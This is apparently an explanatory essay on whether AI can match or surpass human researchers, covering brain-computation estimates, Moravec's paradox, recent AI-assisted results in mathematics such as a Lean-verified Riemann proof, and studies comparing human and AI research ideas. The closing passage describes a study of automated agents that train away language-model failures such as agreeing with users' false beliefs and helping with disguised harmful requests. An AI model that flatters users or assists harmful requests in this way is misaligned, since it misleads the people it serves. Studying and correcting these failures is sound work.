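Carlsmith relied most on counting signals between neurons. The brain has between $10^{14}$ and $10^{15}$ synapses, and he thinks an average neuron fires between 0.1 and 1 times a second. Multiplying these gives $10^{13}$ to $10^{15}$ signals a second. If a computer needs between 1 and 100 operations to reproduce the effect of each signal, it needs $10^{13}$ to $10^{17}$ operations a second. The brain also has roughly $10^{11}$ neurons, and allowing between 100 and a million operations a second to model when each one fires gives the same range.

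Another method compares an image-recognition program with the visual cortex. The program Carlsmith chose uses about $10^{10}$ operations a second when it classifies ten images a second. If people use 1 per cent of the visual cortex for this job, and fully matching them would take 100 times as much computing, the estimate for the whole brain is between $10^{15}$ and $10^{16}$ operations a second. Carlsmith calls these assumptions "very made-up", and other assumptions widen the range.

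| Starting point | Operations per second for a whole brain |
|---|---|
| Moravec's figure for the retina | $10^{12}$ to $10^{15}$ |
| Signals between neurons | $10^{13}$ to $10^{17}$ |
| Image recognition in the visual cortex | $10^{13}$ to $3\times10^{17}$ |
| Neural-network models of the retina | $10^{16}$ to $10^{20}$ |

Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that $10^{15}$ would be enough to match the brain, given the right software. Most other estimates fall inside his main range. *Artificial Stupidity* cites a ceiling of about $10^{17}$ from Bostrom, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil used $2\times10^{16}$ in Scientific American's *The Coming Merging of Mind and Machine* (2008).

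We can now work out how much a machine would save by leaving out the body. Suppose, generously, that only the cortex matters, and that computing is proportional to the number of neurons. The estimate then falls to 19 per cent of its previous value, and since

$$\log_{10}(0.19)\approx-0.72$$

this is a reduction of about 0.7 orders of magnitude, where one order of magnitude is a factor of ten. Carlsmith's main range covers four orders of magnitude. Moravec reported in 1978 that the cost of computing had been falling tenfold every five years. At that pace, the saving is worth about three and a half years of progress, whereas the uncertainty about the brain is worth twenty.

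The true reduction is probably smaller. Carlsmith's range depends largely on synapses, and Byrnes notes that the cerebellum has a smaller share of the brain's synapses than of its neurons. Byrnes thinks a machine could do without much of the cerebellum, which he sees as a way to cope with slow biological nerves. But he estimates the reduction from dropping irrelevant work, such as processing smells, at perhaps a factor of two. If only a tenth of the cortex did the thinking that invention requires, the reduction would reach 1.7 orders of magnitude, but nobody has shown that such a small part could work alone.

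Kurzweil's forecast shows that uncertainty about how much computation it takes to match the brain matters much more than the share of the brain that controls the body. He expected a $1,000 computer to match a human brain by around 2020. At the price of a chip that Carlsmith cites from that time, $1,000 bought about $10^{13}$ operations a second. That would be enough at the low end of Carlsmith's range of estimates, but 2,000 times too little by Kurzweil's own estimate.

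The saving is also unlikely to decide whether machines can match people at all. Fugaku, a billion-dollar Japanese supercomputer, could already perform $4\times10^{17}$ operations a second in 2020, more than the top of Carlsmith's main range. Its owners still had no program that could do a scientist's job. Carlsmith emphasises that creating and training the right software is a separate problem from having a computer that could run it.

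It would matter more for the number of copies a computer could run. If a human-level researcher needed $10^{17}$ operations a second, Fugaku could run four of them, and if $10^{13}$ were enough, it could run 40,000. Counting only the cortex would multiply either number by about five. That increase would be useful, because the case for an intelligence explosion relies on running many copies. But engineers can measure how much computation an existing model needs, so estimates from the brain are useful mainly for systems that nobody has built yet.

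### Ten bits a second

Another set of numbers seems to better support the idea that thinking takes only a small part of the brain. Zheng and Meister (2024) estimated in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* that people act at about 10 bits a second, although their senses gather about a billion. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A very fast typist presses about ten keys a second, and English is so predictable that each letter carries only about one bit. Speaking, memorising digits and solving a Rubik's cube give similar rates.

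The small number includes only actions that change the result of a task. As *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains, pressing a different key counts, but pressing the same key harder or twitching an unrelated muscle does not. The large number comes from the light-sensitive cells called cones. According to *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons*, each of the 6 million cones in one eye sends about 270 bits a second, for a total of 1.6 billion. Most of this never reaches the brain. *The restless brain* puts the amount leaving the retina at only about a million bits a second, because the optic nerve has about a million fibres.

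Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist who did not take part in the study, told The New York Times (2024) that Zheng and Meister had left out the unconscious signals the body uses to stand, walk and recover from a trip, and that including them would give a vastly higher rate. But he found the case for a very low rate convincing for conscious tasks. So controlling a body probably involves much more information than typing or speaking.

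Zheng and Meister measured how much information thinking produces, which can be tiny compared with the computing behind it, so their result doesn't show that thinking needs little computing. A chess player who chooses among 32 legal moves produces five bits, whether she thinks for a second or an hour. A mathematician who spends a year deciding whether a conjecture is true produces one bit. Zheng and Meister consider it an unsolved puzzle why such slow behaviour involves so many neurons.

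The low rate is better evidence about communication. A person can pass on an idea only as fast as they can speak or type it, and in that time a computer can send another computer a whole library. Better equipment may not help people much. Zheng and Meister suggest, half in jest, that someone typing through a brain implant with a huge number of channels might communicate about as fast as someone on the phone.

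### Moravec's paradox and the state of robotics

In the same 1978 essay, Moravec observed that computers were worst at what people find most natural, such as seeing, hearing, language and common sense. The program MACSYMA could already do algebra and calculus that its users would otherwise have left undone, while vision programs could manage tasks like deciding whether there was a screw at the end of a shaft. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he wrote that it was fairly easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but hard or impossible to give them a one-year-old's perception and mobility. This became known as Moravec's paradox.

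Moravec's explanation was that animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has refined these skills until they feel effortless. Abstract reasoning is recent, and it feels difficult because we are not very good at it. If this is right, machines should surpass people more easily at mathematics than at clearing a table.

Byrnes describes two schools of thought about what this implies for machines. One expects machines to become much more efficient than brains at programming and invention, because evolution was barely selecting for either. The other holds that evolution built a lot of finely tuned machinery into the brain, which engineers will struggle to reproduce. Byrnes is sceptical of both. Chess is evidence for the first school. The long failure to program common sense supported the second, at least until engineers began training large models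 on text.

The paradox has weakened in one respect, because language was on Moravec's list and machines now handle it well. In 2016 Scaruffi thought that a machine able to read a novel might be 50 or 100 years away, and doubted that it would do what people do with a text, such as find analogies with other books. Within a decade language models could do both, whether or not they understand the text. Scaruffi's prediction about football has proved more accurate. In October 2026 LeCun complained that no robot comes close to what an eight-year-old can do without training, which is much the same complaint Moravec made in 1988.

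Driverless taxis are the main exception, but a car's body is easy to control. It only has to steer, speed up and slow down, on roads that people built to be predictable, while avoiding contact with other objects. A household robot has to grip soft, slippery and fragile objects it has never handled before.

Moravec expected the gap to close once computers could process as much data as the brain's sensory regions. If Carlsmith's estimates are about right, large computers passed that point years ago, so a shortage of computing power cannot fully explain the gap. A shortage of examples probably also contributes. Developers can train a language model on billions of pages that people have written, but there is no comparable record of what hands feel when they tie a shoelace. A robot has to gather much of that experience itself in real time, or learn it in an incomplete simulation.

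Given Moravec's paradox, we should expect robots to be clumsy even while computers excel at calculation, so the state of robotics is weak evidence about whether machines can out-invent people in mathematics or software.

### Does abstract thought need a body?

Supporters of embodied cognition, the view that thinking depends on having a body, could reply that this treats reasoning and movement as more separate than they are. In their 2000 book *Where Mathematics Comes From*, George Lakoff and Rafael Núñez argued that people understand abstract mathematical ideas through physical ones, thinking of a set as a container and of addition as movement along a path. If they are right, a machine with no physical experience might manipulate mathematical symbols without understanding the ideas they represent.

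Brain scans give this view some support. In 2016 Marie Amalric and Stanislas Dehaene scanned 15 professional mathematicians and 15 other academics while they judged whether spoken statements were true, false or meaningless. When the mathematicians thought about advanced mathematics, they used areas that also respond to numbers and simple arithmetic, and made little use of language areas. Some of these areas lie in a part of the cortex that also helps guide the eyes and hands. So advanced mathematics seems to build on an older sense of number and space.

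But overlap in a brain scan does not show that one ability depends on the other. In 2018 Amalric, Dehaene and a colleague scanned three blind mathematicians, one of them blind from birth, and found that they used the same network as sighted mathematicians. Mathematicians evidently do not need sight to develop it. We cannot use scans to test whether they need a body, because there is nobody without one to compare them with.

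Language models learn mainly from text and code and have never moved a limb, yet ChatGPT supplied the main idea for solving Erdős's 60-year-old problem. A system can evidently reach a very high level in mathematics without a body, whatever a body contributes to mathematical ability in people. The models also do mathematics differently from people, who hardly use the language areas of their brains for it. This is another reason to distrust calculations like Millidge's, which match a machine with one region of the brain and predict that it will have that region's abilities.

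A defender of embodiment can object that people with bodies wrote the text the models learned from. The models may have inherited the ideas of containers and paths from human language, just as a blind person learns from books that the sky is blue. This is quite possible, but it would mean that writing can pass on what bodies contributed to mathematics, so a machine wouldn't need a body of its own to use it.

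An experimenter may know from the feel of a valve or the look of a solution that something has gone wrong, but never put this knowledge in a paper, so a machine can't learn it by reading. It can prove theorems or write programs without such knowledge, but to invent a new material it will need sensors and robot hands that can acquire it, or people in the laboratory who already have it.

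## What have machines discovered or invented so far?

How much credit a machine deserves for a discovery depends on who chose the problem, who found the idea that made it tractable, and how we know the answer is right. In the best-known early example, people did nearly all the inventing.

### Proteins and algorithms

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. For about fifty years, biologists tried to predict the shape from the order of the amino acids. In 2020 Google DeepMind's program AlphaFold did this accurately enough to rival laboratory measurement for many proteins. The organisers of a prediction contest tested the program on proteins whose shapes laboratories had measured but not yet published. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes the program's neural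 network, which learned from structures that experimenters had collected in a public archive over decades. Hassabis and John Jumper, who led the work, shared in the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

AlphaFold has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins, but the ideas behind it came from people. For example, biologists had noticed long before AlphaFold that amino acids that touch each other tend to change together as species evolve, so the network compares a protein with its relatives in other species.

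The machine has a larger role in DeepMind's AlphaEvolve. A person supplies a starting program and a rule for scoring it (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, *AlphaEvolve*, 2025). A language model then proposes changes, a computer runs and scores each new version, and the best versions become the starting points for the next round.

AlphaEvolve's best-known result concerns multiplying matrices, which are rectangular grids of numbers. The school method needs 8 multiplications for two 2×2 grids, but in 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that needs 7. A 4×4 grid is a 2×2 grid of 2×2 blocks, so applying his method twice takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications instead of 64. AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48 and works for grids of complex numbers. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rule, but no person had found those steps. Anyone can check them by multiplying out the formulas.

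### A run of results in mathematics

In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, used the company's Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*. The conjecture, which dates from 1939, was that if a map defined by polynomial formulas stretches space by the same non-zero factor everywhere, other polynomial formulas can undo it. A mathematician can check a counterexample by multiplying out the formulas to confirm the constant factor, then confirming that the map sends two different points to the same place, so that nothing could undo it. *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that others had verified the result by the next morning.

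Anthropic also asked an unreleased research version of Claude to resolve the Riemann Hypothesis. The model failed, but produced a new result on a related problem about prime numbers, which Anthropic describes as an unintended by-product. Alpöge and a colleague, Ralph Furman, examined the work, and another employee worked with Claude to put it into a form a computer could check. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* called the result AI's first major advance on the distribution of primes, but stressed that the hypothesis was no closer to a solution.

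### The Riemann Hypothesis

In 1859 Bernhard Riemann studied what mathematicians now call the zeta function, which links the whole numbers to the primes:

$$\zeta(s)=\sum_{n=1}^{\infty}\frac{1}{n^s}=\prod_{p}\frac{1}{1-p^{-s}}$$

The sum runs over all positive whole numbers $n$ and the product over all primes $p$. The sum and product are equal because every whole number above 1 is a product of primes in exactly one way. The formula works only when the real part of $s$ is greater than 1, but Riemann extended the function to all other complex numbers except 1. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, which mathematicians call the trivial zeros. Riemann conjectured that every other zero has real part 1/2.

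The zeros control how far the number of primes can stray from its expected value. There are 78,498 primes below a million, and Carl Friedrich Gauss's formula gives about 78,627, as Datta (2026) notes in *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle*. A zero with real part $\beta$ contributes an error that grows like $x^\beta$ as one counts primes up to a larger number $x$. The zeros come in pairs with real parts $\beta$ and $1-\beta$, so the errors are smallest when every real part is exactly 1/2. In 1976 Lowell Schoenfeld showed that the hypothesis would guarantee, for every $x$ of at least 2,657, that

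$$|\pi(x)-\mathrm{li}(x)|<\frac{\sqrt{x}\,\ln x}{8\pi}$$

where $\pi(x)$ is the number of primes up to $x$ and $\mathrm{li}(x)$ is Gauss's estimate. For a million the limit is about 550, and the actual error is 129. For a trillion, which has about 37.6 billion primes below it, the limit is 1.1 million.

On 20 November 2026, Alpöge posted a four-page note saying he believed he had found a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis with Claude. He released about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a mathematical proof, instead of a paper. The note's timeline runs from 6 October to 16 November, according to *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026).

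Alpöge chose the approach, building on a method that Sergei Stepanov published in 1969. Stepanov had proved a counterpart of the hypothesis for certain curves over finite fields, which are number systems with finitely many elements. He needed to show that a curve could not have too many points, and did so by constructing a polynomial that was zero at all of them. A polynomial of degree $D$ has at most $D$ roots, and a repeated root counts as many times as it repeats. If the polynomial has a root repeated $m$ times at each of $N$ points, then

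$$mN\le D,\qquad\text{so}\qquad N\le \frac{D}{m}$$

If a polynomial of degree 1,000 has a root repeated ten times at each point, there are at most 100 points. But finding repeated roots involves derivatives, and whole numbers have no obvious counterpart to differentiation.

Alpöge already had a simplified version of the problem in which two quite different ideas, one of them new, gave a very simple proof of a celebrated weaker result. He wrote that he guided Claude to a similar situation in the real problem. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, by thezvi, quotes him as saying that these ideas "led us" to a chain of theta lifts. A theta lift turns a highly symmetrical function belonging to one group of symmetries into one belonging to another. Each lift in the chain does the job of one repetition of a root. Claude then suggested using $\sqrt X$ lifts for a sum over primes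 up to $X$, or 1,000 lifts for primes up to a million.

Accounts differ on who had the central idea. Maier credits Claude with the chain, while Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* credits Alpöge with the chain and Claude with its length. Alpöge referred to "us," which doesn't settle the question. He added that Claude made tens of comparable contributions and "far outpaced me near the finish line."

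This account comes from one participant, who works for the company that sells Claude. He admitted in a footnote that he was not yet expert in the parts Claude had worked out, and that his description of them "might make zero sense". Alpöge's guidance evidently mattered and Claude did much of the hard mathematics, but nobody outside the collaboration can yet say more precisely how much credit each deserves.

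The announcement's timing also attracted suspicion. Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics* reports that Anthropic had listed its shares the day before, in the largest stock-market debut in history. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), which cites the Associated Press, Alpöge made the discovery late on 15 November and asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for permission to announce it. TechRadar's *Claude helps Anthropic mathematician solve a 167-year-old math problem* quotes Alpöge calling the timing "horrible" and the cynical view of it false. Eisenstadt and Metz's *Anthropic researcher claims AI helped solve 150-year-old Riemann hypothesis* reports that Anthropic declined to comment. The company had an obvious interest in good news that week, but that doesn't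 affect whether the proof is correct, which anyone with a large enough computer can check.

### How others checked the proof

Volunteers started checking at once. On 21 November the communities around Lean and Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics written in Lean, certified both the statement and the proof. IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想* (2026) reproduces their joint announcement. Two organisations behind the software, the Lean Focused Research Organisation and the Mathlib Initiative, endorsed the certification.

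Lean can confirm that a proof establishes the theorem stated at the top of a file, but not that this theorem is the Riemann Hypothesis. Alpöge had used Mathlib's existing definition of the hypothesis, which specialists had vetted. The volunteers isolated that definition in a separate file and used two independent programs to confirm that it matched the theorem in his library exactly. Dozens of people also compiled the library without errors. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* reports that a rebuild on an isolated machine exactly reproduced all 61.5 billion bytes of the exported proof.

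A fault in Lean itself might still have let a false proof through. Lean's small core program, the kernel, tests each step of a proof against fixed logical rules. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and that a bug in one is unlikely to recur in another. Several of these versions accepted the proof. Two versions also come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false one, provided that standard set theory is sound.

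The volunteers also derived a well-known consequence. In 1984 Guy Robin showed that the Riemann Hypothesis is equivalent to a statement about $\sigma(n)$, the sum of the numbers that divide $n$, namely that

$$\sigma(n)<e^{\gamma}\,n\,\ln\ln n\qquad\text{for every } n>5040$$

where $\gamma$ is a constant, about 0.577. For instance, the divisors of 10,080 add up to 39,312, and the limit is about 39,878. Maier reports that Alpöge's proof yields this inequality when combined with an existing Lean library, and that the combined result passed the comparison test. This is reassuring because the inequality doesn't mention the zeta function, so it would be hard to derive from a proof that had quietly used the wrong definition.

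By 22 November the official kernel had accepted every file separately, but some long runs over the whole exported proof had still not finished. *The Strange, Dark Tale Of The Woman* (Singal, 2026) examines a widely shared claim to have refuted the proof, and reports that by 2 December the experts thought everything had held up.

The certificate also covers part of the generalised Riemann Hypothesis, which extends Riemann's conjecture to related functions. These include Dirichlet L-functions, which mathematicians use to study primes in regular sequences such as 3, 13, 23 and 33 (the numbers ending in 3). unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that the verified theorems cover Dirichlet L-functions but not the many broader families that mathematicians often include in the generalised hypothesis. Alpöge expects to prove more of these cases in time.

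The Clay Mathematics Institute, which in 2000 offered a million dollars for each of seven famous problems, still listed the hypothesis as unsolved on 22 November. The listing was procedural, since the institute's rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, at least two further years and general acceptance by mathematicians. Its president, Martin Bridson, nevertheless spoke of an announcement of "historic significance", as quoted in The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*.

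### A correct proof that nobody understands

ENTER.CO reports that Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto considers the proof extremely likely to be correct but says no human understands it yet. *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, in Hindustan Times, reports that James Maynard of the University of Oxford was 98 or 99 per cent certain that the proof was right. But *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, also in Hindustan Times, reports that he said it was too early to tell how much of it was a deep conceptual breakthrough and how much used existing techniques.

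The form of the release made this harder, because the library has around 819,000 theorems and lemmas but no comments, and Alpöge has not published an explanation in English beyond his note. Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* quotes him as saying, "The Lean is full of garbage obviously, but compiles." He expects mathematicians to simplify it greatly. Datta reported on 29 November that one team had already cut the code to about 76,000 lines, which would be less than 1/200 of its original length. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has posted a draft explanation of the methods.

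Some mathematicians think the achievement is small if it doesn't bring understanding. Terence Tao of the University of California, Los Angeles, compared it to strip-mining, which yields all the fruits but leaves the landscape barren. The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics* quotes him as saying that mathematicians had learned almost nothing from it. Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University objected that the proof does not answer the question "why?"

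These are good reasons to want a better proof, but they are weaker as evidence about what machines can find, because a person who proved the hypothesis in an unreadable manuscript would still have proved it.

### Fluids and a dispute over priority

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For a fluid that cannot be compressed, with its density set to 1, the main equation is

$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t}+(u\cdot\nabla)u=\nu\nabla^2u-\nabla p+f$$

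Here $u$ is the fluid's velocity at each point, $p$ its pressure, $\nu$ its resistance to flow and $f$ any outside force. The left side is the acceleration of a small piece of fluid. Another of the Clay problems is to determine whether a smooth flow always stays smooth or its speed can become infinite after a finite time, which mathematicians call blow-up. Under the official problem statement, a blow-up produced by a smooth outside force would count as an answer.

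In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its internal model had found such a forced blow-up. ENTER.CO reports that the project cost 15 million dollars and used 10,000 AI systems in parallel. On the same day, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted forced blow-ups for simpler fluid equations, also found with the help of AI. The general strategy came from Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had spent several years constructing such blow-ups.

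Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI tackled the problem after learning of the method he and Alpöge were using. He also alleged that Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI researcher, had pressed him to drop Alpöge as a co-author because Alpöge worked for Anthropic. Bubeck called this "false and inflammatory", and Scientific American reports that OpenAI denied all the allegations. The dispute affects how much the result shows about machine insight. If OpenAI's researchers knew which method was promising, they could have spared their model the task of choosing an approach, which is one of the hardest parts of the work.

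On the day of the Riemann announcement, Alpöge and Buckmaster posted a 79-page paper claiming blow-up without any outside force. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* calls this result stronger than OpenAI's. However, the proof depends on a numerical certificate that they had not released when Hindustan Times examined the paper that week, so it was less secure than the Riemann proof.

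### Hundreds of manuscripts and 68 open problems

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts from the model behind its Navier–Stokes claim (*Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, 2026). Many came with Lean proofs, but the company warned that the others could contain errors, so the manuscripts can't all be counted as confirmed discoveries.

The release included a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which puts all the zeros of the zeta function to the left of some fixed line with real part below 1. If that line were at 0.9, errors in counting primes would grow roughly like $x^{0.9}$, instead of $x^{0.5}$ as under the full Riemann hypothesis. Jonathan Keating of Oxford had never expected to see a proof in his lifetime, but he told Hindustan Times that the released proof uses many things that people had toyed with and never put together. He thought at first glance that Alpöge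 and Claude's proof used "completely different ingredients".

Epoch AI's FrontierMath Erdős set consists of 68 open problems from the hundreds that Paul Erdős posed. AI models have solved 2 of them (about 3 per cent) on a fixed budget, and there are reports of 5 solutions in all (about 7 per cent). That is still remarkable for problems that mathematicians had left open, but it is far less than the news might suggest.

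### An enzyme with two discoverers

On 23 September Anthropic announced that Claude had helped to discover a novel system of enzymes, which are proteins that speed up chemical reactions (Reuters, *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*, 2026). A research group in Copenhagen disputes the credit. Its members told The New York Times that they had studied the system for four years and had shared their findings with Claude (*Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, 2026).

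If they are right, people had chosen the system and done much of the work before the model contributed anything. More generally, scientists now discuss unpublished work with language models, so an idea that seems to come from a model may have come from a person in the same conversation. To find out which produced it first, one would need the full record of what information each had and when.

### Is this insight or search?

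Sceptics say that these systems search through combinations of human ideas until one works. This accurately describes AlphaEvolve, and Keating's remarks about the quasi-Riemann proof support the sceptics' view. Claude's Riemann proof also draws on many existing theories from across number theory.

However, much human discovery is recombination too. Andrew Wiles completed his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1994 by proving part of a conjecture about elliptic curves. Gerhard Frey had suggested the link between the conjecture and the theorem, and Ken Ribet had proved it. Wiles's proof is still considered insightful, even though it relied on their work. Tao himself said in March 2026 that a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis would probably need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between areas of mathematics. A person who found such a connection would be credited with a major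 achievement.

Nor can blind search explain the results. Suppose there are 1,000 known techniques and a proof needs the right five in the right order. With repeats allowed, there are

$$1000^5=10^{15}$$

possible sequences. If 10,000 AI systems each tried one sequence a second, they would need about 3,200 years to go through them all, and real proofs have far more than five steps. A system that succeeds in weeks must be able to tell promising combinations from hopeless ones. In a person, we would call much of that ability insight, whatever it feels like from the inside.

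A stricter test is whether machines can create new concepts, which mathematicians call theory-building. Hindustan Times gives the example of negative numbers, without which no calculator could subtract three from two. It is unknown whether Claude did anything like this. A correct proof can also consist largely of routine work. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken had a computer check nearly 2,000 cases to prove in 1976 that four colours are enough for any map. If the shortened Riemann proof rests on a few powerful new ideas, it will be strong evidence of machine insight, but if it remains a huge patchwork of known methods, it will be better evidence of stamina and breadth of knowledge.

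There is less doubt that people chose the problems. They posed the Jacobian conjecture, the Riemann Hypothesis, the Navier–Stokes problem and the Erdős problems, and judged them worth solving, long before any model worked on them. Claude's result about prime numbers is a partial exception because nobody had asked for it, but it was a by-product of an attempt on a famous problem.

The human partner may also matter a lot. Claude failed when Anthropic first asked it to resolve the Riemann Hypothesis, and succeeded a few months later with Alpöge choosing the approach. That suggests his guidance was essential, but the model may have improved in the meantime, and his announcement did not identify the version he used. The mathematician Steven Strogatz, quoted in The Algorithmic Bridge, called the pair "a very skilled AI jockey riding a very fast AI horse". Alessandro Maria Masullo, working without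 AI, has written a rival draft of more than 900 pages, but it is incomplete and has known gaps, so it does not yet establish whether a person would have found a proof unaided.

### Successes that reach the news

Companies announce their successes and say much less about failed attempts. A laboratory that solved problems at Epoch's rate of 2 in 68 would need about 24,500 attempts to produce 722 solutions, and readers would see only the solutions. It is therefore hard to infer the models' reliability from a list of their achievements, and controlled comparisons with people are more informative. DeepMind did report results for a whole set of more than 50 mathematical problems. AlphaEvolve matched the best known answer on about 75 per cent of them and improved on it in about 20 per cent.

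The same selection can affect which famous problems machines solve. Problems become famous because people find them hard, and some of them may happen to suit machines. As thezvi points out, this explanation works less well for the Riemann Hypothesis, because people had often named it in advance as a warning sign of dangerously capable AI.

Nearly all the strongest cases come from fields where results are easy to check, as Zitnik's contrast between mathematics and biomedicine would suggest. A computer can test millions of AlphaEvolve's programs and reject any Lean proof with a faulty step, so a model can make a huge number of mistakes without much harm. AlphaFold could learn from structures that laboratories had already measured, but an AI-designed drug needs new trials in patients.

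The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom thezvi quotes, expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to work for anything that can be definitively tested, including improvements to AI itself. *Understanding AI* allows that this may be so, but also that such ability may not extend far beyond abstract fields like mathematics and programming. Only part of AI research resembles those fields. Measuring whether a change makes a program run faster takes minutes, but finding out whether a new training method produces a better frontier model can take weeks on an expensive cluster of computers.

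## How do machines and human researchers compare on the same task?

We can't tell from machines' speed, memory and breadth of reading, which Noah Smith stresses in Noahpinion, or from lists of their successes, whether they do better research than people. Smith quotes a report that AI tools had helped reclassify about 100 of Erdős's problems as solved. Most of that help was a form of literature search, but according to the report, a model found an original proof with little human input in at least two cases.

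A shared task is better evidence because people and machines face the same question under known limits, and the scores cover failures as well as successes. But the comparison can mislead if researchers who get an afternoon and a small fee don't do their best work, or if judges who can tell which entries came from a machine mark them differently.

### Ideas before and after anyone tries them

*Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) is the best-known comparison of research ideas from people and machines. Forty-nine language-technology researchers each wrote one idea on a topic such as reducing bias or factual errors in language models. For each person's idea, an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced one on the same topic. A language model then rewrote all the ideas in one style, and in a small check experts could not tell the machine's ideas from the people's.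 The 79 reviewers gave the machine's ideas an average of 5.64 out of 10 for novelty and the people's ideas 4.84. The machine's ideas scored slightly lower for feasibility, but that difference could easily be chance.

The human ideas were probably not the researchers' best. The researchers spent an average of five and a half hours on the task, 37 of the 49 came up with an idea on the spot, and they typically ranked the idea they submitted near the middle of their own past ideas. Reviewers also disagreed a lot. When Si and colleagues split the reviewers into two groups and compared which ideas each group put in the top or bottom quarter, the groups agreed 56 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

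A year later, Si, Hashimoto and Yang tested whether the ideas worked in *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025). They recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each one an idea on a topic the researcher had chosen. The machine had generated 24 of the ideas, and people had written the other 19. Each researcher spent about 100 hours on the experiments and wrote a short paper. Reviewers who did not know where the ideas came from then scored the finished projects.

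| Average score out of 10 | People's ideas, before | People's ideas, after | AI's ideas, before | AI's ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Scores for the AI's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures, because reviewers of the finished projects noticed weaknesses that reviewers of the proposals had missed. The AI's initial lead disappeared, but the final difference across 43 projects could be due to chance, so its ideas were not clearly worse.

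Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out in 2024, so both results are old. The closest recent counterpart is *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026), in which 11 reviewers assessed 96 proposals from six newer models and 96 papers that people published in 2026. On a scale from 0 to 100, the proposals scored 4 points lower than the papers for presentation and 20 points lower for expected success. This resembles the earlier finding that machine ideas read better than they work.

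However, the reviewers labelled 86 per cent of the proposals as AI-generated, compared with 39 per cent of the papers, so hiding the source did not work very well. The papers also had an advantage because they described completed work. The six models did not include the best from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Even so, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, one of the six, scored higher than the human papers for soundness and contribution.

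### Do copies of a model think of different things?

A thousand copies of an AI researcher are little more useful than one if they all propose the same experiment. Si and colleagues had their agent generate 4,000 ideas on each topic, but only about 200 were distinct by an automatic measure of similarity, and later batches had fewer new ideas than earlier ones.

Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026), in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, studied the kinds of idea that models tend to propose. For each of 11,683 published papers, they found four to eight earlier works that it seemed to build on. They then gave nine models the titles and abstracts of those works and asked for a new idea. The motivation was to connect separate bodies of work in 12 per cent of the human papers, but in 47 to 64 per cent of the machine ideas, depending on the model.

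They sorted motivations into seven kinds and measured how evenly each source used them with

$$H=-\frac{1}{\log_2 7}\sum_{c=1}^{7}p_c\log_2 p_c$$

where $p_c$ is the share of ideas of kind $c$. $H$ is 0 if every idea is of one kind and 1 if all seven are equally common. The human papers scored 0.93 and the models between 0.55 and 0.76. The instructions probably explain part of this gap, since they told the models to look for gaps across the papers, which invites them to connect things. The comparison also sets one model against thousands of human authors, each of whom may be just as repetitive. But it is the right comparison for an explosion, in which copies of a few models would replace a large and varied profession.

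Repetition may be fairly easy to reduce. Zhong and colleagues gave each agent its own topic and let later agents read earlier proposals. For the model K2 Horizon, these changes raised the diversity of ideas about machine-learning systems from 49 to 85 per cent on their measure, almost exactly the human level. They did much less to bring the proposals closer to what human researchers went on to do.

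### The same model succeeds and fails

Two studies from the summer of 2026 tested whole research projects. Both relied mainly on Claude Opus 4.8, but they reached nearly opposite results.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) studied ten kinds of bad behaviour in language models, such as agreeing with a user's false belief or helping with a disguised harmful request. For each behaviour, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained a small model for about half an hour, received a score and tried again.

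The score combined three to five benchmarks. If the untrained model scored $s_0$ on a benchmark and the trained model scored $s$, with 1 as a perfect score, the method had closed this fraction of the gap:

$$c=\frac{s-s_0}{1-s_0}$$

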